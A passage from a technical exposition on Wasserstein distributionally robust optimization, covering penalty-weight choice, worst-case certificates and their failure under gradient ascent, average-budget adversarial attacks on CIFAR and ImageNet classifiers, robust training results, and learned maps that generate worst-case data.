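The input change is inversely proportional to the gap between $\gamma_x$ and its threshold of about 2.67. Lowering $\gamma_x$ by 1% increases the change by 3% when $\gamma_x = 4$, but by 27% when $\gamma_x = 2.8$.

Near the threshold, lowering the weight can change the direction in which a point moves as well as the distance. For a quadratic loss, the displacement along a principal direction with gradient $g$ and curvature $\lambda$ is $g/(2\gamma - \lambda)$. Suppose one direction has gradient 1 and no curvature, and another has gradient 0.1 and curvature 2. At $\gamma = 10$, the point moves 0.05 in the first direction and 0.006 in the second. At $\gamma = 1.01$, it moves 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. A tester should therefore inspect the altered data at both high and low weights.

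### Dividing the change between inputs and labels

For large weights and squared costs on both parts, the input moves by $\nabla_x\ell/(2\gamma_x)$ and a numerical label by $\partial_y\ell/(2\gamma_y)$. The ratio of the weights therefore determines how the change divides. In the regression example this holds exactly at every pair of weights above the threshold:

$$\frac{|\delta_x|}{|\delta_y|} = \frac{|w|\,\gamma_y}{\gamma_x}.$$

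The worst-case loss depends on the weights only through $A = w^2/\gamma_x + 1/\gamma_y$, so different weights can produce the same loss from very different data. All three pairs of weights below have $A = 1.5$.

| $\gamma_x$ | $\gamma_y$ | $\delta_x$ | $\delta_y$ | Loss | Charge for the input | Charge for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
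| 16 | 0.8 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The first and third rows come from the same model with the same loss, but the third has mainly altered labels, while a tester who reads only the first might conclude that the model is fragile when inputs move. The tester cannot tell from the loss which weights are right, so a report of a worst-case loss should also state how much of the change was to inputs and how much was to labels.

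Each class label either flips or stays the same, so $\gamma_y$ controls how many flip. With logistic loss and fixed inputs, flipping a label raises the loss by more than the penalty when the margin exceeds $\gamma_y$. To flip 5% of the labels, the tester can therefore set $\gamma_y$ to the 95th percentile of the margins, provided that percentile is positive. When inputs can also change, the tester has to run the full search to find the number of flips.

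### Bounded losses and sudden jumps

If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, the worst case stays finite. Moving a point can raise its loss by at most $M$, so any move whose transport cost is above $M/\gamma$ adds more penalty than loss. The achieved radius is therefore at most $M/\gamma$.

The best destination can jump as the penalty weight $\gamma$ falls. Suppose the loss is the probability a model gives to the wrong class, $\ell(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-10(x-1)})$, and the data point is at 0, where the loss is almost zero. With squared cost, the best destination stays within 0.0004 of the data point until $\gamma$ falls to about 0.62. It then jumps to about 1.16, where the loss is 0.83. Just after the jump, the penalty cancels almost all of the gain in loss, so the surrogate changes continuously.

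Gradient ascent from the data point misses this jump. The search stays at a small local maximum near 0 until $\gamma$ is below about 0.006, a hundredth of the weight at which the true worst case moved. In a large sample, points jump at different weights, so the average loss may look smooth even though individual points move abruptly.

Bounding the inputs has a similar effect. In the regression example, with the label fixed and $x$ restricted to between −5 and 5, the worst-case input rises to 5 as $\gamma_x$ falls to 2.25, and stays there until $\gamma_x$ reaches 1. It then jumps to −5, and the loss jumps from 40.5 to 60.5. Ascent from the original $x = 1$ still ends at 5, because the loss initially rises in that direction. Running the search from several starting points is therefore most important at low weights, where the result from a single starting point may appear stable even though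 the worst case has changed.

### Sweeps on MNIST

In the MNIST experiments of Sinha and colleagues, the main penalty weight was $\gamma \approx 0.37$, about 0.04 times the average length of an image vector (9.21). At half that weight, concavity failed for more of the training data, and the differences in robustness between their method and competing methods were less clear.

Sinha and colleagues then trained networks at a range of weights and attacked all of them at one fixed weight. Performance declined smoothly as the training weight rose above the attack's. Lowering the training weight made the networks more robust, but with diminishing gains. They connect these diminishing gains to the difficulty of the search at low weights.

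They also lowered $\gamma$ separately for single images until each network misclassified them. The higher the weight at which an image is first misclassified, the more easily it can be made to fail, and the altered image shows what the model confuses it with. For one image of an 8, their robust network ended up predicting a 3, while a network trained by projected gradient ascent predicted a 0. They judged their own network's mistakes to be consistently reasonable visually, because the altered images resembled the predicted digits.

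Volpi and colleagues tried a much wider range of weights, 11 values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$. They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across all weights, after one and four rounds of altering images.

| Test digits | Ordinary training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3% | 28.4–33.1% | 30.4–34.6% |
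| MNIST-M (MNIST on photographic backgrounds) | 54.8% | 53.9–58.3% | 56.7–60.1% |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6% | 40.5–43.9% | 41.8–45.0% |
| USPS (scanned postal digits) | 78.9% | 75.8–78.1% | 76.3–78.4% |

Accuracy shows no clear trend in $\gamma$, and the differences between weights are often no larger than the variation between runs. On the first three collections, adding rounds helped more reliably than any choice of weight. On USPS, all 44 combinations of weight and number of rounds did worse than ordinary training. Volpi and colleagues explain that USPS is very similar to MNIST, so preparing for distant shifts lowers accuracy there without any benefit.

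$\gamma$ may still matter, because the search settings could have hidden its effect. Each search took 15 steps of size 1. At the lowest weights, the penalty probably had almost no effect in so few steps, so the number of steps rather than $\gamma$ limited the movement. At $\gamma = 10^4$, ascent with a half-squared pixel cost is stable only for steps below about 0.0002, so steps of size 1 would overshoot badly.

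This also weakens their comparison of costs, which favoured distances between features over distances between pixels after one round at $\gamma = 10^4$. The same weight does not produce the same amount of movement under different costs, and the pixel search may not have converged. A fairer test would make the images change equally under both costs, according to some common measure.

Volpi and colleagues could not choose $\gamma$ in advance, so they also trained seven models, at weights from 1 down to $10^{-6}$, and used whichever was most confident about each test image. This improved accuracy in several of the tests, and more rounds improved it further, but accuracy on USPS again did not improve. They compared the results with those of seven ordinary models trained from different random starts, so the gain does not come merely from having seven models. However, choosing a model by its confidence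 is risky under distribution shift, because a model can be confident and wrong.

With $\gamma = 1$, the method also beat dropout, a standard regularisation technique, on the three more distant collections. ADDA, which trains on unlabelled images from the target collection, did clearly better than this method on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN.

### Street scenes

The second set of experiments used SYNTHIA, a dataset of computer-generated driving scenes. The model assigns a class such as road or building to every pixel, and the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. Volpi and colleagues trained on one place and condition and tested on other places in five conditions. They used one round of data generation with $\gamma = 1$, a weight they called arbitrary, and saw no strong link between the weight and the results. The table shows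 averages over the five test conditions for two of the training sets.

| Training scenes | Test place | Ordinary training | Altered images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway at night | New York-like city | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Highway at night | Old European town | 14.5 | 23.0 |
| New York-like city in spring | Highway | 15.8 | 13.5 |
| New York-like city in spring | Old European town | 24.6 | 22.2 |

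The method improved most of the averages and always helped when the training scenes were at night. Volpi and colleagues suggest that ordinary models become tuned to dark scenes and that the altered images correct this. The spring results show that the same weight can also make a model worse, depending on the training data.

### Why the radius shrinks during training

With $\gamma$ fixed, the achieved radius is about $E\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(4\gamma^2)$. Training usually reduces the gradients of the loss, so it also reduces the radius. For logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the input has length $\|w\|/(1 + e^m)$ at margin $m$. If $\|w\|$ stays the same while a point's margin grows from 0 to 4, the gradient becomes 28 times smaller and the point's contribution to the radius about 770 times smaller. Robust training also reduces the gradients directly, because the surrogate adds a penalty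 on them.

Sinha and colleagues compared networks trained by different methods under the same attack weight. The average distance between the original and altered images differed by orders of magnitude between methods, and it was smallest for their own method. They used this distance as a measure of stability, because short distances indicate small gradients near the data.

Comparing models at the same $\gamma$ subjects the flatter model to a smaller shift. For two linear losses with slopes of 1 and 2, the worst-case rise is four times as large for the steeper loss at the same $\gamma$, but only twice as large at the same radius. To compare how two models cope with the same amount of shift, the tester should match the radius.

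The radius can also vary during training. Sinha and colleagues trained a program to balance a pole on a cart while the penalty altered the simulated motion. The radius changed with the program's behaviour, so they could not define an equivalent fixed limit for rival methods. The fixed penalty still worked well. With a pole twice as heavy, the program balanced it for an average of 334 out of a possible 400 steps, compared with 150 after ordinary training.

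To keep the radius constant, training can adjust the weight as it goes. If $\hat\rho$ is the current achieved radius and $\rho$ the target, the update is

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + s(\hat\rho - \rho),$$

with a small step $s > 0$. This is gradient descent on the dual objective $\gamma\rho + E[\phi_\gamma]$. A falling radius lowers $\gamma$, so the trainer needs to check that it stays above the curvature threshold, which may itself change as the loss flattens.

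### Choosing the weights

A target radius is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, and finding the weight that achieves it is a one-dimensional search. For a squared Euclidean cost, a good first guess is

$$\gamma = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{E\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{\rho}}.$$

The tester runs the ascent, measures the average transport cost, and raises $\gamma$ if the cost is above the target or lowers $\gamma$ if it is below. With separate weights for inputs and labels, the tester can set two targets, such as an average input change and a share of flipped labels. The tester has to adjust both weights together, because each affects both kinds of change.

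Cross-validation does not provide a target for a stress test, because lowering $\gamma$ never reduces the worst-case loss of a fixed model. It can help in training, but with held-out data from the same population, it selects the weight that works best without a shift. For this reason, Volpi and colleagues say that $\gamma$ "cannot be properly cross-validated" when the target population is unknown. With data from several populations, a trainer can hold out one population at a time, which at least tests the weight against a real shift.

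Statistical theory suggests choosing the radius of the ambiguity set based on sampling error, making the set just large enough to contain the true distribution, or to bound the true loss, with a chosen probability. In their work on nonparametric regression, Liu and colleagues review how fast this radius can shrink as the sample size $n$ grows. General results require a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ for data in $d$ dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data. For models with a fixed number of parameters, later work reduced the order to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the radius takes only four times as much data.

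The constants in such results are often too loose to use directly. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* instead repeatedly samples from the data, measures each sample's Wasserstein distance from the original data, and sets the radius from these distances at a chosen confidence level. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a reference radius from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set a limit that new values rarely exceed. According to the paper, this radius controls one quantile but does not ensure that the true distribution lies in the set.

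All these radii measure how well the sample represents its own population, so they shrink as the sample grows. But collecting more data in West Virginia does not reduce the difference between its population and Maryland's. Birrell and Shen similarly distinguish between a shrinking radius, which suits regularisation against overfitting, and a fixed one, which suits adversarial training. A stress test for deployment shifts also needs a radius that does not shrink to zero with more data.

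Past shifts are therefore the most direct guide. With labelled samples from several states or years, a tester can measure the transport cost between pairs of them and use a typical or a large value as the target. The tester can also use these samples to set the relative weights. Dividing each column by the size of its past changes gives a typical change in any column the same transport cost, and the observed changes in labels can guide the choice of $\kappa$. In high dimensions, the tester has to correct for the distance that sampling alone creates between two samples.

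*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* develops this idea by learning radii from separate tasks. The 2026 paper reports that learned radii could make the sets considerably more reliable but did not consistently improve the decisions based on them. Using a radius learned from past data also assumes that future shifts will be of similar size. Testing at several multiples of the radius, and reporting the loss and the altered records at each, shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

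## What the computed worst case guarantees

A stress test returns altered data, their average loss and the average transport cost of the changes. The worst-case loss at a radius equal to that average cost is therefore at least as high as the loss found. To prove that it is no higher, the tester needs a certificate, which is much harder to compute correctly for a neural network.

### Two bounds from one run

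Suppose a tester alters the data at an average transport cost of $r$ and calls the result $P$. Then $P$ lies within radius $r$ of the nominal distribution, so

$$V(r) \ge E_P[\ell],$$

where $V$ is, as before, the worst average loss within a given radius. This lower bound holds even if ascent stopped early or $\gamma$ was below the curvature threshold. It also extends to smaller radii, because moving only a quarter of each record's weight costs a quarter as much and produces a quarter of the rise in loss.

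The duality theorem supplies an upper bound, the certificate, for every penalty weight and radius:

$$V(\rho) \le \gamma\rho + E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma].$$

For a fixed $\gamma$, the certificate is a straight line in $\rho$ that touches the curve $V$ at the achieved radius. The table shows both bounds for the regression example with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 4$, where the record moves to $x = 2$, $y = 0$ at a transport cost of 1.5.

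| Radius | Lower bound from the altered data | True worst-case loss | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.375 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 24.5 | 26 |

At a radius of 6, the lower bound is weak because the altered data use only a quarter of the budget. A second run at $\gamma = 3.5$ would make both bounds exact at that radius.

### How ascent produces a false certificate

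The certificate requires the exact surrogate, which is the maximum of the loss minus the transport penalty, but ascent computes this difference at only one point. If that point is not the global maximum, the computed sum can be lower than the true worst-case loss.

Suppose the regression model fits a record exactly, with $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, and let $\kappa = 1$. As noted earlier, ascent never leaves the record and returns a surrogate of 0 for every $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ and a radius of 0.4, the computed certificate is 0.4, but the true worst-case loss is 1. If the tester minimises over $\gamma$, as the duality theorem suggests, the best weight appears to be $\gamma = 0$, which lowers the certificate to 0. Minimising over $\gamma$ tends to make such errors worse because it tends to select weights at which the search failed.

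When the objective $h$ is concave, the tester can correct for an unfinished search. If the downward curvature of $h$ is at least $m$ everywhere, the maximum exceeds the value found by at most $\|\nabla h\|^2/(2m)$, with the gradient taken at the point where the search stopped. In the earlier run at weights (3, 2), 15 steps reached 5.65. Adding the correction of about 0.35 gives the true maximum of 6.

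For a neural network, this requires a proven limit on the loss's curvature over the whole region a point might reach. The local check Sinha and colleagues suggest does not provide one. Some of their MNIST images failed even that check, so for those images the certificate relies on the assumption that ascent found the true worst case.

### From a sample to a population

So far the bounds concern shifts away from the sample $P_0$. A guarantee about shifts away from the population $P_{\text{pop}}$, from which the sample came, needs an allowance for sampling error. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

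$$\sup_{P:\, W_c(P, P_{\text{pop}}) \le \rho} E_P[\ell] \le \gamma\rho + E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma] + \epsilon_n(t)$$

for all models, radii and penalty weights at once. The error term is

$$\epsilon_n(t) = \gamma b_1 \sqrt{\frac{M}{n}} \int_0^1 \sqrt{\log N(Mu)}\, du + b_2 M \sqrt{\frac{t}{n}},$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants. The covering number $N(Mu)$ is the size of the smallest set of models such that every model's loss is within $Mu$ of the loss of some model in the set, at every data point.

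For models with $d$ parameters in a bounded range, trained on $n$ examples, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a million parameters and 60,000 images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4, ignoring constants, which is too large to be useful if the loss lies between 0 and 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses. Their plots leave out the error term. Without it, the certificate was nearly equal to the worst-case test loss close to the achieved radius. That test loss also came from a penalised search.

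A tester with a fixed model and fresh data can do much better. The covering number is there because training chose the model using the same sample. Without that choice, and with a loss between 0 and $M$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$, for a penalty weight chosen in advance. With 10,000 fresh records and 95% confidence, this is $0.012M$. Allowing a choice among ten penalty weights raises it only to $0.016M$.

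One can also enlarge the radius until the ball around the sample contains the population. Bai and colleagues derive guarantees of this kind, but they bound the probability of failure by $K\exp(-Kn\varepsilon^D)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra radius and $D$ the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\varepsilon^D$ is about $10^{-925}$. No conceivable dataset is large enough to make this bound useful unless $K$ is enormous.

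If the question is only how the model behaves on changed versions of a particular test set, there is no sampling error. Sinha and colleagues give the chain

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z:\, c(z, z_i) \le \rho} \ell(\theta; z) \;\le\; \sup_{P:\, W_c(P, P_{\text{test}}) \le \rho} E_P[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + E_{P_{\text{test}}}[\phi_\gamma].$$

The left side is the worst case with a separate limit on each point, so the certificate also covers ordinary adversarial attacks. The certificate becomes loose at large radii. If the loss is between 0 and $M$, the certificate exceeds $M$ once $\rho > M/\gamma$. Lowering $\gamma$ to avoid this eventually puts $\gamma$ below the curvature threshold.

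A certificate for cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label, also limits the error rate. Every misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, so a certificate of 0.2 implies an error rate of at most $0.2/\log 2 \approx 29\%$.

### Attacks on trained networks

An attack is a search for altered data, so the error rate it causes is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. A network that withstands one attack may fail against a better one.

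Sinha and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST in five ways: ordinary training, their penalty method, and adversarial training with the fast gradient method, its iterated version or projected gradient ascent. All five networks classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. They then attacked the networks by projected gradient ascent, with a limit on how much each image could change. All four robust methods made fewer errors than ordinary training, and the penalty method made the fewest, even though one competing network had trained against this kind of attack. This advantage shrank with larger training budgets, and the penalty method did worse against large attacks than competitors trained under the maximum norm.

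These attacks limited the change to each image separately, but the theory behind the penalty limits the average change across images. Bai and colleagues note that earlier work on Wasserstein training generally tested its networks with per-image limits. They attacked leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, under both kinds of limit. The table gives the networks' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks, and the score-gap loss measures how far the correct class's score is ahead of the others.

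| Limit applies to | Attack | Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image | AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Root-mean-square distance | Cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Root-mean-square distance | Score gap | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Root-mean-square distance | Score gap, zero for misclassified images | 45.5% | 61.7% |

An average budget allows at least as much damage as the same limit on each image, so the true accuracy under an average budget cannot exceed 57.7% in the third column. The results of 61.3% and 79.0% are higher because the attacks are weak, not because the networks are robust. Only the last attack reveals the extra damage that an average budget allows.

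Even that attack was far from the worst case. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, separate the search for errors from the allocation of the budget:

1. For each correctly classified image, pick the wrong classes with the highest scores.
2. Move the image in steps that raise one such class's score relative to the correct class's, until the prediction is wrong.
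3. Halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one repeatedly, to find an error close to the boundary, and keep the nearest error over all the classes tried.
4. Solve a linear program that decides how much of each image's weight to move.

Earlier attacks moved the full weight of every image to whatever point the search returned, even if that point was still classified correctly or was well past the boundary. The table shows the accuracy of one network per dataset, with a radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two columns on the right use a root-mean-square budget.

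| Data | Unaltered | Limit on each image, AutoAttack | Bai and colleagues' attack | Le and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 46.7% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 14.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 15.3% | 2.7% |

Le and colleagues' search led to the lowest accuracy under this budget on all 18 networks they tested. When the budget limited the average distance instead, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell to 12.9%.

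Part of this collapse comes from the type of budget rather than the network. Suppose every image is exactly 16/255 from an error. A limit of 8/255 on each image causes no errors, but a root-mean-square budget of 8/255 can move a quarter of the images into errors, and an average-distance budget of 8/255 can move half of them. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little unless the report also states the type of budget.

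### Comparing models by worst-case loss

Cross-entropy is convenient for ascent, but a lower worst-case cross-entropy does not imply a lower worst-case error rate. Le and colleagues prove that, with fixed labels, worst-case loss and worst-case error rate rank all models in the same order for every dataset and radius only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant that may depend on the label, and cross-entropy does not have this form.

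For example, suppose there are two classes and each record can move only a limited distance. Model A gives every correct label a probability of 51%, wherever the input moves, so it makes no errors and has a cross-entropy of 0.67. Model B gives the correct label a probability of 49.9% on nine-tenths of the records and almost 100% on the rest, and these probabilities don't change within the allowed distance. B is wrong on 90% of the records, but its worst-case cross-entropy is lower than A's, at 0.63.

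Le and colleagues also found that accuracy and cross-entropy can rank two networks in opposite orders. They compared one trained network with eight others on the CIFAR-10 test set, and under attack one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the first network. A tester who cares about errors can use cross-entropy to guide the search, but should then count errors and allocate the budget to maximise them, as Le and colleagues do.

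### Upper bounds without a search

Some methods estimate the upper bound without running ascent. Bai and colleagues convert their first-order estimate of the worst-case loss into an estimate of accuracy. If the average losses of correctly and wrongly classified images stay roughly constant, a rise in the overall average loss must come from a change in their shares. Let $B$ be the average loss on misclassified images. The fraction of the original accuracy that survives is then at least about

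$$\frac{B - V(\rho)}{B - V(0)}.$$

The calculation takes at most about 1.5 seconds per 100 images, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. However, the estimate is valid only as the radius approaches zero. At a limit of 8/255 per image, the estimate for some networks was higher than their accuracy under an actual attack, so it was not a lower bound. Bai and colleagues warn that users may apply the method outside its valid range.

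Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, derives bounds that hold at every radius and do not require a smooth loss. Let $g_i(s)$ be the largest rise in loss that a move of transport cost at most $s$ can produce from data point $i$. For $n$ equally weighted points,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{s \ge \rho} \frac{\rho}{s}\, g_i(s) \;\le\; V(\rho) - V(0) \;\le\; \bar g(\rho),$$

where $\bar g$ is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below any $g_i$. The lower bound gives each point its own budget of $\rho$, which is enough to move a share $\rho/s$ of the point's weight at cost $s$. The upper bound treats every point as if it were as fragile as the most fragile one.

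In the three-person example, the people at 1 and 4 must move one year to reach an error, and the person at 0 must move two, so $\bar g(\rho) = \min(\rho, 1)$. At a radius of 2/3, the lower and upper bounds are 0.56 and 0.67, and the true error rate is 0.67. At a radius of 1, the bounds are 0.83 and 1, and the true rate is 0.83.

A single record very close to an error can make the upper bound uninformative. If one record in 10,000 is at distance 0.01 from an error and the rest are at distance 1, a radius of 0.01 produces an error rate of about 1%, but the upper bound is 100%.

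Computing $g_i$ exactly for a deep network is usually infeasible, so Chu bounds how far each layer's output can move when its input moves by $t$, and combines the bounds layer by layer. The usual method multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. Under the maximum norm, a layer of sigmoid functions has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, so this method bounds the change in its output by $t/4$. Chu's bound is $\tanh(t/4)$, which never exceeds 1. At $t = 8$, the usual bound is 2 and Chu's is 0.96.

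This refinement does not tighten the Lipschitz bounds for linear layers, ReLUs or cross-entropy, so the bound for a plain ReLU network is still a product of Lipschitz constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a factor of 1,024, so a radius of 0.01 allows the loss to rise by about 10. The method is more useful for networks with bounded-output layers, such as softmax and normalisation layers.

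### Robust training on image benchmarks

The attacks above suggest that training against an average budget should help. Bai and colleagues propose two ways to do so but do not test them. Test results do exist for a framework by Anh Tuan Bui and colleagues, which lets the opponent's objective depend on both the original input $x$ and the moved input $x'$. With a limit on each image, as Bai and colleagues explain, the objective $\ell(f(x'), y)$ gives ordinary adversarial training. The objective

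$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta\,\ell(f(x), f(x'))$$

gives TRADES, a popular method that combines accuracy on the original images with stable predictions around them. Here $f$ is the network's prediction, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two aims.

Bui and colleagues replace the strict limit with a transport cost that equals the distance up to $\varepsilon$ and grows at a rate of $1/\tau$ beyond it. A small $\tau$ penalizes longer moves heavily without forbidding them. They adjust the penalty weight during training to keep the average cost near $\varepsilon$.

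Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that this framework, like ordinary adversarial training, suffers from robust overfitting, in which training past a certain point lowers accuracy on attacked test images. Their method first moves the images as Bui and colleagues do, then gives more weight to those with high losses, within a KL budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and attacked it with ten steps of projected gradient ascent, with a limit of 8/255 on each image.

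| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack, best pass | Under attack, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Bui and colleagues' framework | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| Moving and reweighting | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

The framework improved on ordinary adversarial training by only 0.3 points at the best training pass and 1.4 at the last. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were practically equal at their best. Reweighting reduced the drop in accuracy between the best pass and the last, but stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right moment gave higher accuracy than running the framework to the end. Choosing that moment requires separate validation data. The test also limited the change to each image separately, so it doesn't measure how well any of these methods withstands changes that are limited only on average across images.

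Liu and colleagues support their method with a generalisation theorem. It bounds the test loss under a limit of $\varepsilon$ per image by the robust training loss at a slightly larger radius, $\varepsilon + \sigma$. For an average-distance budget, the probability of failure is at most

$$e^{-nb}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma}{D + 1},$$

where $b$ is the KL budget, $D$ is the diameter of the data space, and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover that space. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it avoids the main weakness of Sinha and colleagues' theorem.

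But it depends heavily on the dimension of the data. With 50,000 images, their default budget of $b = 0.1$, $\sigma = 8/255$ and $D \ge 1$, the theorem is informative only if fewer than about 900 balls suffice. Liu and colleagues point out that natural images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10, but covering a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 still takes around $10^{39}$ balls of that radius.

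The algorithm also differs from the theorem in that it only reweights the altered images in each batch. The theorem's ambiguity set uses the KL divergence from the moved distribution to the final one, which lets the final distribution put some weight on entirely new points. The algorithm's training loss can therefore be lower than the loss in the theorem.

### Guarantees and real shifts

Every guarantee in this section applies only to the set of distributions that the tester defined, and a real shift may lie outside it. For example, a change of lighting can brighten a photograph by a tenth of the full range, which changes each pixel by about three times the benchmark limit of 8/255. Robust training can do harm when the set is wrong, as in the equal-weight simulations and the USPS tests described earlier.

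A tester can check whether past shifts fall within the radius. If Maryland lies within the chosen distance of West Virginia, a valid certificate covers Maryland, even if the opponent's altered data look nothing like Maryland's. A low certificate is therefore reassuring, but a high one doesn't show that the model will do badly in Maryland, because it may reflect some other distribution within the radius. In the three-person example, the error rate under $Q$ was only half the worst case at the same distance. For deep networks, testers can reliably compute certificates mostly at small radii, and few population shifts are that small.

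The objection is weaker for deliberate attacks, because a real opponent does search for the most damaging change. Sinha and colleagues restrict their claims to small perturbations of this kind and regard efficient certified training against large ones as an open problem. The objection is also weaker for the lower bound, because a person can examine an altered record on which the model fails and judge whether it could occur, whatever the ball contains.

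Sinha and colleagues' cart-pole experiment also gives some evidence that robust training helps with shifts that were not part of the training. During robust training, an opponent altered the pole's state after each step to reduce the reward, with a penalty on the size of the change. The reward was highest when the pole was vertical. The tests instead halved or doubled the pole's mass and length, and made gravity five times weaker or stronger. The table gives the average number of steps the pole stayed up, out of a possible 400, over 1,000 trials.

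| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Light pole, long pole or weak gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust program did much better in all three harder environments and no worse in the others. It also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the altered states made it explore more. It probably succeeded because the opponent tilted the pole away from vertical, and the harder environments also made the pole less stable. Practice with a tilted pole would not prepare the program for a different kind of shift, such as swapping the controls that push the cart left and right.

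## Learning a map that generates worst-case data

Gradient ascent produces one altered copy of each data point it starts from, so a tester who collects 10,000 new images has to run 10,000 new searches. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, propose learning a single function $T$ that turns any data point into its altered version. The most direct way to train $T$ is to maximise

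$$E_{P_0}\big[\ell(\theta; T(Z)) - \gamma\, c(T(Z), Z)\big].$$

The tester can then alter a fresh input with one evaluation of $T$, without computing any gradients of the model.

With a fixed penalty weight, computing a worst case from $n$ data points splits into $n$ separate searches, so the computation needed for ascent grows only in proportion to $n$. The main advantage of a map is therefore its speed on new inputs. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also argues for learning a map because computing a worst case takes a linear program with about $n^2$ variables, but that applies to programs that let weight move between any two data points.

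### One function for every input

In the regression example, the worst-case map has a simple formula. The model predicts $2x$, and with the label fixed and $\gamma_x = 4$, the input moves by half the prediction error:

$$T(x, y) = x + \tfrac12(2x - y) = 2x - \tfrac12 y.$$

This takes the record $(1, 1)$ to $x = 1.5$, as before, and a new record $(3, 4)$ to $x = 4$ without a search.

For a neural network, $T$ has no such formula, and a map that is too simple may miss changes that raise the loss by more than the charge. Suppose two records have prediction errors of 1 and −1, and $T$ can only shift every input by the same amount $b$. The average loss minus charge is then $0.5 - 2b^2$, so the best shift is zero. Searching separately for each record's worst-case input would raise this average from 0.5 to 1. A map that ignores labels has the same problem when records with the same input have opposite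 errors. In their image experiments, Cheng and colleagues give the network the label as well as the input.

No map can achieve a higher average loss minus transport penalty than the average robust surrogate. A learned map therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as does an ascent stopped before it reaches the maximum. Neither gives a certificate, which requires an upper bound.

### When a map is enough

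A map sends each point to a single destination, whereas a transport plan may split a point's weight among several. By Brenier's theorem, the cheapest plan is a map if the nominal distribution has a density, the cost is squared Euclidean distance and both distributions have finite second moments. Xu and colleagues use the theorem to prove that the penalised problem has the same optimal value whether one optimises over maps or over distributions. Their proof also covers objectives that are not averages of a loss.

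For an average loss, the penalised problem does not require the data to have a density, because one best destination per data point is enough. When the radius is fixed, the opponent may have to split the weight at a point between destinations. With the three people and a radius of 1, half the weight at 0 has to move, which a function cannot do because it sends all the weight at a point to one place. If people were spread evenly between 0 and 1 years, the opponent could use any budget exactly, up to the transport cost of moving everyone, by moving everyone above some cut-off.

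Neural networks restrict the map further because they are usually continuous. In the example with evenly spread people, everyone above the cut-off moves to exactly 2, the nearest error, and everyone below it stays, so the worst-case map jumps at the cut-off and merges many people into one point. A continuous, invertible map can do neither, although it can come close by squeezing people into a narrow range just above 2.

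These difficulties disappear for smooth losses above the curvature threshold. With the cost $\tfrac12\|z - x\|^2$, the best destination $z$ satisfies

$$x = z - \tfrac1\gamma\nabla\ell(z),$$

so no two starting points share a destination. A lemma by Cheng and colleagues implies that the map then stretches distances by a factor of at most $\gamma/(\gamma - L)$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient. This factor is 2 at $\gamma = 2L$ but 11 at $\gamma = 1.1L$. Close to the threshold, a network may therefore have to learn a very steep function.

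### Blocks of invertible maps

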